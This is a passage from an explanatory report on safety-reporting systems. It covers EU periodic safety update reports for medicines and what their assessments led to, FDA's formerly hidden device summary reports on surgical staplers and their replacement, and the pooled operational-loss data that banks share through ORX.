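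If the PSURs contain no such evidence, however, the committee can't use the assessment just to make the leaflets match. EMA insists on this in its explanatory note and expects companies to correct inconsistent leaflets through other procedures. The restriction keeps the assessment focused on new data and may be needed to finish it on time. But Polish patients could still lack a warning that Spanish patients already have, even after regulators have reviewed all the products together.

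Adding a warning also takes more work. Members of the safety committee don't see every national leaflet, so each country's regulator has to agree with the companies where the new wording goes. When the national regulators agree on a change unanimously, companies have 105 days from that agreement to apply for it. For a medicine with an EU-wide licence that was part of the assessment, the Commission's decision changes the leaflet directly.

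Sometimes the committee can't resolve a question before the assessment ends. If the medicine has an EU-wide licence, the committee can use a formal procedure to require more data within two to six months. National licences have no equivalent procedure. EMA suggests several alternatives, including national regulators informally sharing the follow-up work when several companies are involved. The usual solution is to return to the question in the next PSUR, which for an old medicine could be three years away.

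All the companies in the assessment receive the same assessment report, which contains data from one another's PSURs. EMA does not redact this data before sharing the report, but the companies may use what they learn only for the assessment. If one company fails to submit a PSUR, EMA contacts it but goes ahead with the others, so the review may be missing some of the evidence it was meant to bring together.

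### Which medicines report less often, or not at all

Under the standard schedule, a company must submit a PSUR every six months from the day its medicine is authorised, even if the medicine is not yet on sale. The six-monthly reports continue until the medicine has been on the market for two years. The company then reports yearly for two years and every three years after that.

The intervals get longer mainly because each new half-year adds proportionally less information. If sales are steady, a medicine's second half-year on the market doubles the experience with it. After ten years, another half-year adds only 5 per cent. But a reaction reported on the first day of a three-year interval may not appear in a PSUR for three years and three months, because the company then has 90 days to write a report covering more than a year. Long intervals are therefore acceptable only if someone is looking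 for signals in the meantime.

Regulators can depart from the standard schedule for reports, and at each assessment they reconsider how often they need them. They may ask for more frequent reports if doctors start using a medicine for a new disease or in children, or if there are signs of misuse. Medicines with a conditional licence, which regulators grant before they have complete evidence, stay on a six-monthly cycle.

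EMA treats low use as a reason for longer intervals between reports, even though regulators know least about medicines that few people have taken. If only fifty people take a medicine in six months, a report on them will seldom support any firm conclusion, and waiting allows more data to accumulate.

Generic medicines, homeopathic products, traditional herbal medicines and products licensed on the basis of well-established medical use are normally exempt from PSURs. Regulators can still demand reports on them, for example when the original manufacturer no longer holds a licence and nobody else is reporting on the substance. EMA says an unresolved safety question is not enough reason to require PSURs from generic manufacturers, because the original manufacturer must report all the relevant information it has, including EudraVigilance cases that involve generics.

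A July 2025 amendment to EU rules requires companies to monitor EudraVigilance and use its data alongside their own. The original manufacturer can therefore find injuries among people who took a competitor's version, but it may not know how many people took that version. If it includes those injuries in its count but divides by only its own sales, the injury rate will be too high.

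## What medicine reports have led regulators to do

The assessment of a periodic safety update report (PSUR) can lead to a new warning in the leaflet, as it probably would for the migraine tablet. How often this happens is hard to say, because EMA's yearly figures give the number of assessments but not their outcomes. The main studies cover only biological medicines, such as antibodies and hormones made with biotechnology, and only the years before the EU reformed its rules in 2012.

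### What the yearly totals leave out

EMA's safety committee started 911 PSUR assessments in 2025 and issued 906 recommendations, according to EMA's *KEY FIGURES IN 2025*. EMA's *Annual activity report 2025* (2026) breaks down the assessments finished in each of the last five years.

| Medicines assessed | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU-wide licence only | 575 | 542 | 570 | 618 | 604 |
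| Some with EU-wide and some with national licences | 49 | 46 | 37 | 51 | 45 |
| National licences only | 287 | 272 | 239 | 244 | 257 |
| Total | 911 | 860 | 846 | 913 | 906 |

The same publications do not report how many of these recommendations changed a licence. The closest figure is the 432 medicines whose product information, the official text for doctors and patients, was updated in 2025 because of new safety data. Those data came from every source, including trials and signals, so dividing 432 by 906 would not give a success rate for PSURs.

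EMA publishes outcomes for signals. Its safety committee assessed 60 in 2025, with 21 of those assessments still unfinished. Two-thirds of the finished assessments (26 of 39) led to new product information, 12 led to no more than routine monitoring, and one led to a wider formal review.

A similar table for PSURs should be possible, because many of the individual outcomes are already public. HMA, the network of heads of Europe's national medicines agencies, explains on its website where to find them. Some appear as European Commission decisions, and for substances with only national licences, EMA lists the assessments that led to a change. Anyone with enough time could count them, but EMA could do it much more easily.

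### What followed from 70 reports

The Dutch medicines regulator gave Ebbers and colleagues access to its confidential files, so they could look at outcomes directly. They took one PSUR for each of 70 biological medicines with EU-wide licences, leaving out vaccines and products extracted from blood. For each report, they recorded what the company proposed to do next and what the assessor asked for.

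| Result of the assessment | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one potential safety concern | 58 | 83% |
| Continued monitoring of an earlier concern | 55 | 79% |
| Poor data quality, or data to add or present differently | 46 | 66% |
| Change to the product information | 27 | 39% |
| No follow-up of any kind | 5 | 7% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different numbers, with 57 reports showing potential concerns and 26 (37 per cent) with a change to the product information. The first number should probably be 58, because the abstract also gives it as 83 per cent, and 57 of 70 is 81 per cent. Most of the paper's subgroup figures for product information changes add up to 26. The scoring also involved judgement. When a second assessor helped to rescore 14 of the products, five had a change in at least one of the 11 yes-or-no results.

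Either way, more than a third of these routine reports led to a change in what doctors and patients read about the medicine. Ebbers and colleagues counted changes to the wording about older safety issues separately, so those changes do not inflate the figure. Only one of the changes was serious enough that the company had to write to doctors directly.

Ebbers and colleagues did not record whether the company or the assessor had proposed each change, and this matters a great deal for judging the assessment. If the company had already drafted the warning, the assessor mainly approved it, but if the assessor had to insist, patients got a warning that the company would not have given them, or not yet. Assessors raised problems with the data in 46 reports, such as missing estimates of patient exposure and tables that disagreed with the text, which suggests that they read closely. But Ebbers and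 colleagues did not examine whether such corrections ever led to a safety measure.

The product information changed after only 3 of 20 reports on medicines more than ten years old, compared with 9 of 24 on medicines in their first five years and 14 of 26 on those between five and ten years old. This supports the longer intervals that regulators now allow between reports on established medicines. However, 60 per cent of the reports on the oldest group still contained potential concerns according to the abstract, or 65 per cent according to the text.

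None of the assessments concluded that the balance of benefits and risks had changed, apart from those of two medicines that were already suspended when their reports arrived. That is reassuring, but 68 reports are too few to show that such findings almost never happen. By the rule of three, the true share could be as high as about 4 per cent, or nearly 40 findings a year if today's assessments were similar.

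### What became of 106 new concerns

For 45 of the medicines, Ebbers and colleagues could also look at the next PSUR. The first reports had raised 106 new concerns about 28 of these medicines. For 69 of the concerns, the company had to review all its data on the suspected harm, and for the other 37 it had to monitor new cases closely.

By the next report, seven of the concerns, or 7 per cent, had led to a change in the product information. Another 55 needed more follow-up, 31 needed none, and 11 had disappeared from the documents without explanation. These add up to 104, so two concerns are unaccounted for. The paper's discussion also gives the share that led to action as 9 per cent instead of 7.

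The 106 requests led to seven changes, but this 7 per cent is a minimum. The researchers looked only one report ahead, and more than half of the concerns were still open at that point. Some of those may have led to warnings later.

The share also depends on how much sorting has already happened. Two-thirds of signals led to changes in product information in 2025, but those signals had already been strictly selected, since EMA sends its safety committee only a small fraction of the potential signals it reviews. A PSUR assessor can ask for a review on much weaker grounds, so most such requests will probably lead to no action. If every request led to a warning, the regulator would probably be requesting too few reviews.

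### Urgent and less urgent changes

Ebbers and colleagues started with PSURs and looked at what followed. *The contribution of periodic safety reports (PSURs) to safety related regulatory actions* (2010) instead starts with 133 safety-related changes to the licences of 15 biological medicines and looks for any mention of a PSUR assessment in the public documents. It counts a change as urgent if a letter to doctors accompanied it.

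| | Urgent changes | Less urgent changes |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 24 | 109 |
| Mention a PSUR assessment | 2 (8%) | 48 (44%) |
| Drew on case reports from doctors and patients | 14 (58%) | 53 (49%) |
| Drew on clinical trials | 9 (38%) | 40 (37%) |
| Drew on pooled data | 2 (8%) | 18 (17%) |

The abstract gives the share of urgent changes that drew on trials as 28 per cent, but 9 of 24 is 38 per cent. With that corrected, the two groups were based on much the same kinds of evidence. They differ in whether a PSUR assessment played a part.

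Counting urgent and non-urgent changes together, PSURs contributed to 50 of the 133, or 38 per cent, a figure that Ebbers and colleagues quote from an earlier study of their own. But PSURs contributed to few of the changes that regulators thought doctors had to hear about at once, which is roughly what one would expect of a document that a company writes months after the first cases arrive. These numbers support the claim that PSURs help to keep product information up to date, but give little support to the claim that they work as an alarm.

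A letter to doctors shows how quickly regulators wanted to act, not how much harm was at stake. Changing the leaflet of a widely used medicine without sending a letter could prevent more injuries than an urgent letter about a rarely used one. The study also included only medicines that had been the subject of at least one such letter by the end of 2009. It therefore left out medicines whose warnings had all been added without a letter, and PSURs may have played a larger part in those warnings.

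### What a mention of a PSUR can prove

Suppose staff at the company that makes the migraine tablet notice in May that many of the patients with liver injuries were taking the same antibiotic. They describe the pattern in the September PSUR, and regulators add a warning the following spring. The public documents would refer to the PSUR assessment, so a researcher would count PSURs as having contributed to the warning, even though the company had found the problem from individual cases four months before it submitted the report.

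The researcher could also make the opposite mistake. The company might discover the pattern only while preparing the PSUR, then apply for a new warning through a separate procedure. If the public documents described only the liver injuries, the researcher would give the PSUR no credit.

A reference to a PSUR therefore shows that the assessment was part of the process that led to a decision, but it can't show who noticed the problem first. The earlier EudraVigilance study, which traced many reactions back to PSURs, comes closer to showing this. Neither kind of evidence can show how much later a warning would have come without the PSUR.

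To answer this question, researchers would need similar medicines without PSURs, but Ebbers and colleagues point out that every medicine had to have them. The 2012 reform may have made a comparison possible by exempting some medicines and lengthening the intervals for others. But regulators chose those medicines partly because they expected few surprises. If fewer problems came to light afterwards, the reason might only be that regulators had chosen well.

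A recent rule change could make references to PSURs even harder to interpret. Since the July 2025 amendment, companies no longer have to notify regulators separately of each signal they validate, according to EMA's EudraVigilance report. More of these signals may now reach regulators through PSURs, so the share of warnings that mention a PSUR could rise even if PSURs were no better at finding problems than before.

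### What PSURs cost for the health they protect

In *The cost-effectiveness of periodic safety update reports for biologicals in Europe* (2013), Bouvy, Ebbers and colleagues compared Europe's medicine safety system as it was from 1995 to 2009 with a hypothetical one without PSURs but with every other safety measure. They estimated that PSURs cost €342,110 for each quality-adjusted life year (QALY) gained. A QALY is a year of life in full health, and a year in poorer health counts as a fraction of one.

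The figure is a ratio of two differences:

cost per QALY = (cost with PSURs − cost without) ÷ (QALYs with PSURs − QALYs without).

PharmacoEcon Outcomes News' *PSURs for biologicals worth their high costs?* (2013) reports that the researchers assumed each PSUR cost between €6,000 and €28,000 in 2006 prices, depending on how many cases it covered. This included the work of both companies and regulators. The sum seems low for documents that often run to hundreds of pages, and if the true cost was higher, the result would be worse for PSURs.

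The researchers estimated the health gains using what they call Markov-chain life tables. This kind of model simulates a group of patients year by year, using fixed probabilities to calculate how many are injured, recover or die. They ran it with and without PSURs to find the difference in health.

The difference came from only two discoveries. Bouvy and colleagues credited PSURs with finding two of 24 urgent safety issues with biological medicines, the same numbers as in the 2010 analysis. One issue was that botulinum toxin, which doctors inject to relax muscles, could spread to distant parts of the body. The other was swelling after doctors used dibotermin alfa, a protein that stimulates bone growth, in ways its licence did not cover.

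In the study's conference abstract, Bouvy and colleagues say they assumed that regulators would have discovered both problems five years later without PSURs, and that the risk to patients fell by 25 per cent once regulators knew of a problem. They also assumed that botulinum toxin spread dangerously in 1 in 10,000 patients.

An invented example shows how much depends on these numbers. Suppose 100,000 patients a year receive a medicine that seriously injures 1 in 10,000 of them, or 10 a year. If regulators learn of the danger five years sooner and their warning prevents a quarter of the 50 injuries expected in that time, 12.5 patients avoid injury. If preventing each injury gains 2 QALYs, the total gain is 25 QALYs. If companies spent €8.5 million writing 500 PSURs at €17,000 each, the cost is €340,000 per QALY, close to the study's result.

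| Change to the example | Injuries prevented | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 25 | €340,000 |
| The warning prevents all injuries | 50 | 100 | €85,000 |
| The risk is 1 in 1,000 | 125 | 250 | €34,000 |
| Discovery would have come one year later, not five | 2.5 | 5 | €1,700,000 |
| PSURs reveal a second danger of the same size | 25 | 50 | €170,000 |

The second and third rows correspond to the only two changes that made the result more favourable in the study's own tests. Both are hard to believe in full. Warnings rarely prevent every injury, and one about dibotermin alfa may have had even less effect than usual, because the doctors using it were already doing so outside its licence.

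The five-year delay is the weakest assumption, because nobody has observed a Europe without PSURs. It may overstate their benefit, since doctors would still have reported cases and companies would still have had to look for patterns. Other methods have probably improved since then. According to EMA, about 85 per cent of the signals that its safety committee assessed in 2025 drew partly on EudraVigilance data. If other methods would have revealed the two dangers within a year, PSURs were far worse value than the study suggests.

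However, the model compares the cost of all PSURs with the benefit of only two urgent discoveries, leaving out the 48 less urgent changes to which PSURs contributed. A health system might be willing to pay, for example, €50,000 per QALY. To bring the cost per QALY down to that level, the 48 changes would together have to produce nearly six times the health gain of the two urgent discoveries. On average, each change would need to produce about a quarter of the gain of an urgent discovery.

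That isn't absurd, but PSURs deserve the credit only if the warnings would otherwise have come much later or not at all. So €342,110 is better read as the cost of using PSURs to prompt warnings, which is what they do worst. The study gives no cost for their main use, keeping product information up to date.

The cost per QALY is also an average over all the reports, so regulators can't use it to decide which ones to drop. If medicines more than ten years old seldom need new warnings, their PSURs probably cost more per QALY than the average, and those for younger medicines less. A regulator could save a good deal of money by asking for fewer reports on old medicines and keeping the rest.

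### Whether closing a false concern is a benefit

In all these studies, a PSUR counts as useful if it leads to a warning or helps reveal a danger. An assessment can also show that a suspected danger isn't real. Suppose further studies found that the antibiotic taken with the migraine tablet harms the liver just as often when taken alone. The warning would then belong only in the antibiotic's leaflet, and doctors would have no reason to stop prescribing the tablet to patients who need it.

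Ebbers and colleagues found that assessments rarely reached this kind of conclusion, even when a concern needed no more follow-up. Some companies had to monitor as many as 34 concerns closely in a single PSUR. If companies keep adding concerns and regulators seldom remove any, the reports get longer and assessors have less time for each concern.

Clearing a medicine of suspicion is useful only if the assessor states that conclusion and gives reasons. If a concern disappears from the next report without explanation, another assessor may raise it again a few years later.

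Assessors have good reason to hesitate, because even a long run without cases can't exclude a very rare harm, as the rule of three shows, and under-reporting weakens such evidence further. When the harm is rare, assessors can usually say only that the evidence no longer justifies special monitoring, which leaves regulators free to return to the question if new cases appear.

The current PSUR format may have improved matters, since companies must now give the outcome of each signal they have finished evaluating. The figures from Ebbers and colleagues predate that requirement.

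### Other medicines and the years since 2012

Many biological medicines act on the immune system, while harm from conventional drugs more often comes from toxicity or overdose. Companies usually know little about overdoses when a medicine is first approved. Ebbers and colleagues suggest that regulators may therefore add this information later, and that PSURs for conventional drugs could lead to different kinds of changes than PSURs for biological medicines, and perhaps to more or fewer of them.

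Among biological medicines, the product information changed after 15 of 26 reports on drugs for cancer and immune disorders, compared with 11 of 44 on all the others. The overall share of 37 or 39 per cent therefore depends on the mix of medicines in the sample, and a sample of blood-pressure tablets could give a very different figure.

Ebbers and colleagues' results are least likely to apply to old substances that many companies sell under national licences. These substances accounted for 257 of the 906 assessments in 2025. The study covered medicines with EU-wide licences and excluded 12 products that shared a PSUR with other products, so it provides little information about assessments that pool evidence from many manufacturers.

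Two later studies address different questions about the reformed system. *Predicting the submission frequency of periodic safety update reports* presents a tool for deciding how often each substance needs a report. Insani and colleagues studied which signals lead to new product information but did not compare PSURs with other ways of finding a problem.

The reform probably raised the share of reports that lead to a new warning, even if the total number of warnings stayed the same. It exempted most generic medicines and lengthened the intervals between reports for established ones, so regulators should receive fewer reports that have little to add. If EMA published outcomes by type of licence and age of medicine, readers could check whether this has happened.

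## When summaries replaced individual device reports

European drug regulators hear of a serious reaction twice, first in an individual report and later in the company's periodic safety update report. For more than twenty years, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let some medical device makers send periodic spreadsheets of injuries and malfunctions instead of individual reports. The FDA kept these spreadsheets out of the public database that doctors and researchers consult, and released their contents only in 2019, as separate files.

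### How the exemptions worked

An American manufacturer normally has to report each death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction linked to its device, usually within 30 days. A malfunction that hurt nobody still counts if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. FDA publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience).

FDA can exempt manufacturers from the usual rules, and in 1997 it began using that power for what it called alternative summary reporting. The exemptions covered specific events with specific devices, and the events had to be well known and well characterised, according to *MDR Data Files*, the FDA web page that now carries the old summaries. FDA granted 108 exemptions, according to the *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* (2019) by Jeff Shuren, who then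 ran the agency's device centre. Shuren added that the product's labelling often described the risks already.

The spreadsheet had one row for each event. Its columns held codes for the type of event and the fault, along with the brand, the model and the date the manufacturer learned of the event. It included no written account of what had happened.

Deaths still needed an individual report, except for sudden cardiac deaths in patients who had received certain heart valves at least five years earlier. Serious injuries could go in the spreadsheet. If a company listed an event that didn't qualify, FDA normally required an individual report, and it revoked some exemptions when companies kept making the same mistake.

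### Sparing the reviewers

The programme had the sensible aim of sparing reviewers repetitive work. Larry Kessler, a former FDA official who had proposed the idea to manufacturers, recalled in Kaiser Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* (2019) that about 15 people were reviewing thousands of reports a month. Many were so alike that reading them one by one was "mind-numbing". A spreadsheet every quarter, half-year or year let reviewers quickly look for new problems or a jump in known ones.

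Once a fault is familiar, its frequency usually matters more than another description of it. If a device has jammed a thousand times, a reviewer will seldom learn anything from the next account of a jam, but might learn something from a count that doubles in one quarter. Drug regulators have used similar reasoning to exempt known reactions from expedited reporting. However, a drug maker has to estimate how many people used the medicine and discuss any increase in harm, whereas the spreadsheets for devices had no column for usage.

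Saving reviewers' time also doesn't explain why the public couldn't see the spreadsheets. FDA attributes this to their format, which was incompatible with MAUDE, but the agency could have posted the files separately, as it eventually did. Kessler remembered that the list of exempted devices was public at first and was surprised to learn that this had changed. Robert Califf, a former head of FDA, told Kaiser Health News that he had never heard of the programme.

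### What happened with surgical staplers

A surgical stapler cuts through tissue and seals it with staples. If it cuts a major blood vessel but fails to seal it, the patient can bleed to death. After a stapler locked up during an appendix operation, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski searched MAUDE and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

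The counts below are FDA figures reported by Kaiser Health News, including in its follow-up article, *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database* (2019).

| Reports | Public database | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Staplers, 2016 | 84 | Nearly 10,000 |
| Staplers and staples, 2011–2018 | About 54,000 | More than 56,000 |

The 2016 figures make the gap look wider than it was. FDA files staplers and the staples they fire under separate product codes, and most of the public reports were under the code for staples, according to FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Certain Surgical Staplers* (2019). Surgeons would have found fewer than 1% of the 2016 reports if they searched only for staplers, but about half of the reports for 2011 to 2018 if they knew to search both codes.

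The missing half made staplers seem to fail less often than they did, and it also made their failures look deadlier, because reports of deaths stayed in the public database, MAUDE, while many malfunction reports did not. Between January 2011 and March 2018, FDA received about 41,000 individual reports on staplers and staples, of which 366, or one in 112, were reports of deaths. Including the 56,000 summary reports, which cover nine more months, would lower the share to about one in 265.

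Public reports were also an unreliable way to compare brands. Medtronic, whose subsidiary Covidien made staplers, used the exemption until July 2017, while the other major manufacturer, Ethicon, said it never had. A former device company manager told Kaiser Health News that sales representatives trying to persuade a doctor to switch products could print out only the public reports. Medtronic's public reports about staples rose from 1,000 in 2015 to 11,000 in 2018, after it lost the exemption. Most of that increase probably came from the change in reporting, but a doctor who didn't know about the exemption could easily have concluded that the staples had become far more dangerous.

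Neither set of reports could show how often staplers fail, because neither included the number of operations. FDA therefore looked at 30 clinical studies, in which malfunctions affected between zero and 19.2 per cent of patients, with a median of 1.8 per cent.

### Whether the programme did what FDA wanted

Kaiser Health News published its investigation on 7 March 2019. The next day, the FDA announced a review of stapler safety that would include seven years of hidden reports, according to California Healthline's *FDA Announces Sweeping Plan To Review Safety Of Surgical Staplers*.

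FDA must have started the review before the article appeared, although the timing suggests that the article caused it. The agency's letter to doctors that day drew on an analysis of 41,000 individual reports, which nobody could have done overnight, and staplers had already lost their eligibility for summary reporting in February. The journalists had been requesting records since the previous September, though, so their questions may have hurried the agency.

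In April, FDA proposed moving staplers for internal use from its lowest risk class, which also contains tongue depressors, to one that requires review before sale. An advisory panel agreed unanimously, and the change took effect in October 2021 (FDA, *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Certain Surgical Staplers*, 2021).

FDA may reclassify a device only on publicly available evidence, so reviewers could not use anything they had learned from the stapler spreadsheets to justify tighter rules while the spreadsheets remained secret. The agency based its proposal to reclassify staplers on individual reports, recalls and published studies.

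FDA defended the programme by saying it freed reviewers to find and act on new or poorly understood risks. The history of staplers doesn't support that claim very well. S. Lori Brown, then an FDA official with access to the summaries, published an article on stapler accidents in 2004. She found more than 5,100 summary reports in the first 28 months and called the 112 deaths reported publicly from 1994 to 2001 a "reason for concern". FDA proposed the new classification 15 years after her article.

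The exemption made it harder for surgeons like Kwazneski to show that their experience was common. FDA had treated stapler failures as well known, but many people who used staplers had no way to learn how many failures there were. Secrecy alone can't explain the delay, though, because much of the evidence that FDA finally used had been public all along.

### The release of the files

Researchers called on the FDA to release all the summaries, but in March 2019 its commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, had no immediate plans to do so, Kaiser Health News reported. By June the agency had changed its position. It posted the data and revoked the last 13 exemptions, which covered dental implants, implantable defibrillators and pacemaker electrodes.

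*Five things found in the FDA's hidden device database* (Lupkin, 2019) reports 5.7 million incidents in the files. FDA counts more than six million records, probably because each correction or update to an earlier report has its own row. Staplers accounted for a small share of the incidents. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists had found that breast implant makers used summary reporting for thousands of apparent injuries, and later FDA disclosures raised that number to more than 350,000.

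FDA had already tried a partial remedy in 2017, when it began requiring each company to file a public "companion" report in MAUDE with the total number of events in its quarterly spreadsheet. Readers could see how many events there had been, but not what had gone wrong in each. A researcher who now adds the companion reports to the released files will count the same events twice.

Other exemptions had a similar effect. Makers of pelvic mesh, an implant that supports the organs, could file one public report for injuries alleged in lawsuits and send FDA the details separately. One such report covered 1,175 injuries. Makers of some heart devices could do the same with cases from patient registries, and a single filing covered as many as 347 deaths.

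Abbott, one of the heart device makers, explained that it did this because the registry data did not identify patients, so the company couldn't tell whether it had already reported a case. Still, counting 347 deaths as one gives researchers a much less accurate total than counting a few deaths twice.

### The programme that replaced it

In August 2018, FDA opened a new programme for summary reports of malfunctions, set out in its *Medical Devices and Device-Led Combination Products* (2018). A 2007 law had called for quarterly summaries of malfunctions in most lower-risk devices, but FDA had kept individual reports for them because some faults needed faster attention. The new programme lets manufacturers choose summaries, and it differs from the old one in several ways.

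| | Old programme, 1997–2019 | New programme, since 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Companies with their own exemption | Any manufacturer of an eligible type of device |
| Events | Known malfunctions and serious injuries | Malfunctions only |
| Schedule | Quarterly, half-yearly or yearly | Quarterly |
| Contents | Coded rows | Codes, a written account and the number of events |
| Public access | None until companion totals in 2017 | In MAUDE |

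FDA decides which types of device are eligible and publishes the list, so manufacturers don't need to apply. By 2019 the list contained more than 5,600 types, including high-risk ones such as cardiac stents and mechanical heart valves. A new type of device normally becomes eligible only after two years, because FDA wants prompt and detailed reports while it is still learning how the device fails. Staplers were not eligible in March 2019, according to the regulatory professionals' society RAPS.

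Under FDA's *Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program*, a company files a separate summary for each combination of brand, model and problem codes. Suppose a company learns between January and March that the alarm failed on 40 infusion pumps of one model and the battery failed on another 15. It files two summaries and gives the number of events in each, 40 for the alarm and 15 for the battery. If one of the alarm failures led to a serious injury, the company must file an individual report for that case.

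A company can also lose the right to use summaries for a particular fault. If the alarm failures require action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public, the company must report within five working days. It must then report every further alarm failure of that kind individually, including those in very similar pumps, until FDA is satisfied that the company has fixed the problem. In other cases, FDA can demand individual reports by writing to the manufacturer. One commenter on the proposal asked for objective criteria for these demands, but FDA refused to set any, saying that public health problems arise in too many different ways.

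Several commenters on the proposal feared that the public would learn less about malfunctions. FDA replied that each summary would include a narrative and a sentence giving the number of events, although it accepted that some reports would reach MAUDE later than before. This meets most of the objection, but counting the reports in a search result can still mislead, because the two reports for the infusion pump cover 55 failures.

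In 2024 FDA said it believed quarterly summaries were as effective as individual reports for finding and monitoring problems with eligible devices. This is plausible for common faults that hurt nobody, because reviewers mainly need to know how many failures occurred. A stronger test would compare how quickly reviewers notice the same fault in each kind of report.

Making the summaries public was the most visible change, but keeping serious injuries out of them may matter more. A reviewer can learn little from a row of codes about why a patient was injured. Even a good written account loses detail when it covers 40 patients.

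### Reports that are late or in the wrong category

The new programme works only if manufacturers correctly separate malfunctions from injuries. That can be hard, because one event may belong in several categories. In its stapler proposal, FDA gave the example of a malfunction that causes sepsis, which could lead to serious injury and later death. Haemorrhage and tissue damage were among the most common consequences in the stapler reports that manufacturers had filed as malfunctions.

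Lalani, Kunwar, Kinard and colleagues (2021), in *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports in Categories Other Than Death*, searched the written accounts in MAUDE for signs that the patient had died. They estimated that reporters had misclassified about 23 per cent of the reports involving a death, filing them under another category such as injury or malfunction.

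The researchers could find these deaths because the individual reports contained narratives. Nobody could run the same check on the old spreadsheets. It would work on the new summaries only if the company mentioned the death in the single account it writes for all the events, and a company that had noticed the death should have filed an individual report anyway.

Individual reports do not always arrive quickly either. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic, Redberg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than four million manufacturer reports from late 2019 to 2022. About 71 per cent arrived within 30 days, and about 9 per cent took more than six months. Many of the rest lacked a usable date. A quarterly summary filed on time can therefore reach FDA sooner than a late individual report.

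### Summaries and trend reports in Europe

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017) also allows summaries to replace individual reports. A manufacturer may use them for similar serious incidents with the same device or type of device if it has found the root cause or taken corrective action, or if the incidents are common and well documented. The manufacturer must first agree on the format, content and frequency of the summaries with the national authority that coordinates the case.

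This is closer in one respect to the programme FDA abandoned than to the one it kept, because serious incidents include injuries and deaths. Requiring a known cause is a useful safeguard because it gives the authority some reason to expect the next incident to resemble the last. But a manufacturer does not have to meet that requirement if the incidents are "common and well documented", which is much how FDA described stapler failures.

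A separate rule in the regulation requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in the frequency or severity of minor incidents or expected side effects if the rise could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks and lead to unacceptable harm. They must state the expected frequency in advance. For example, the maker of a glucose sensor might expect 20 brief signal losses per 10,000 sensors each month and then record 45. The increase might need a report even though no single loss would.

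A change in the rate of events triggers this trend report, so it is neither an individual incident report nor a scheduled summary. It could suit other industries with too many minor events to report one by one, such as the low-speed bumps that robotaxi companies may now leave out of their monthly crash filings. The main weakness is that the manufacturer chooses the baseline. If the sensor's maker had said it expected 50 signal losses, 45 would have looked better than expected.

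A trend report also requires a measure of use, which FDA's stapler spreadsheets lacked. Brown's figures average about 2,200 summary reports a year in the early period, compared with nearly 10,000 in 2016. Staplers may have become less reliable, or surgeons may have used more of them. The EU's trend rule would probably not cover a stapler failure that could have killed someone, since that counts as a serious incident even if the patient is unharmed. But the manufacturers knew how many staplers they had sold, and FDA could have required them to include that number in every spreadsheet.

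## Pooling loss records across banks

Surgeons couldn't see how often staplers failed in other hospitals, because some manufacturers' records went only to the FDA. A bank has a similar problem when it tries to estimate how much it could lose to a fraud or a computer failure, because most of the worst cases happened at other banks. Since 2002, many large banks have dealt with this by sharing anonymised records of their losses through ORX, a member-owned, not-for-profit association.

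The records cover operational risk. *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*, part of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's international standards for bank regulators, defines this as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events. The definition includes fines and lawsuits but excludes bad strategy and damage to reputation.

### What a bank reports

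*Operational Risk Reporting Standards* (Laycock, 2011), revised in 2012, requires ORX members to report every event that cost at least €20,000 before insurance payments and other recoveries. For each event, the bank gives the amount, country, line of business and type of event, as well as the dates when the event began, when the bank discovered it and when the loss first entered the accounts. For losses of €10 million or more, the bank adds details such as the alleged causes.

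Before applying the €20,000 threshold, the bank has to combine losses with the same root cause into one event. If a rounding error overcharges 5,000 customers by €10 each, the bank reports one event of €50,000. Unrelated mistakes count as separate events even when the same employee makes them, so if a clerk makes ten unrelated €5,000 errors, the bank reports none of them to the pool.

One event can also produce several records. In an example from Laycock, a disease outbreak in Hong Kong causes losses in three business lines and the head office, and the bank files four linked records. An analyst who counts records would find four events, much as a reader of NHTSA's files can count one crash several times.

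Each event goes into one of seven categories, which regulators and ORX share but word slightly differently. *Operational and cyber risks in the financial sector* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2020) uses more than 700,000 ORX records from 74 large banks to measure how long banks take to discover losses in each category.

| Type of event | Example | Average days to discovery | Further days until in the accounts |
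|---|---|---|---|
| Internal fraud | A trader hides unauthorised deals | 299 | 149 |
| External fraud | A criminal forges a cheque | 117 | 81 |
| Employment | A worker wins a discrimination claim | 165 | 448 |
| Clients, products and business practices | Staff sell unsuitable investments | 566 | 261 |
| Disasters | A flood damages a branch | 60 | 132 |
| Technology failure | A payment system goes down | 77 | 63 |
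| Processing errors | A clerk enters the wrong amount | 254 | 143 |
| All events | | 251 | 184 |

The categories are more than twenty years old and fit some newer risks badly. A hacker who steals money commits external fraud, while one who shuts down a bank's computers may cause a technology failure, so neither category shows the total cost of cyberattacks. ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Reporting Standards* (2025) add finer categories, along with flags that can apply to losses in any category. The European Banking Authority (EBA) has drawn up its own finer list, which also has a cyber flag. ORX had told the EBA that international banks wanted all regulators to use the same list, because otherwise a bank may have to classify the same loss in several ways.

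### Checking the records and sending them back

Members send data four times a year. Under the 2012 rules, each bank resubmits its whole history each time, including corrections to old records. Since there is no data lock point, the pool's figures for past years can keep changing.

ORX runs tests on the data. If a record looks wrong, the accounting firm PwC contacts the bank and passes on its answer, and a working group decides whether the data are good enough to release. Banks must also have an independent reviewer check their data every year, though the reviewer can be another department of the same bank. These checks are more likely to catch a wrong category or a missing date than a loss that the bank left out.

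Members that submit their own loss data to ORX can download everyone's losses line by line and compare themselves with the rest, according to ORX's *Global Banking Loss Data Service*. ORX shows members the region of a loss but not the country, to make banks harder to identify. When new members submit old records, ORX waits until it can add those of at least four banks together.

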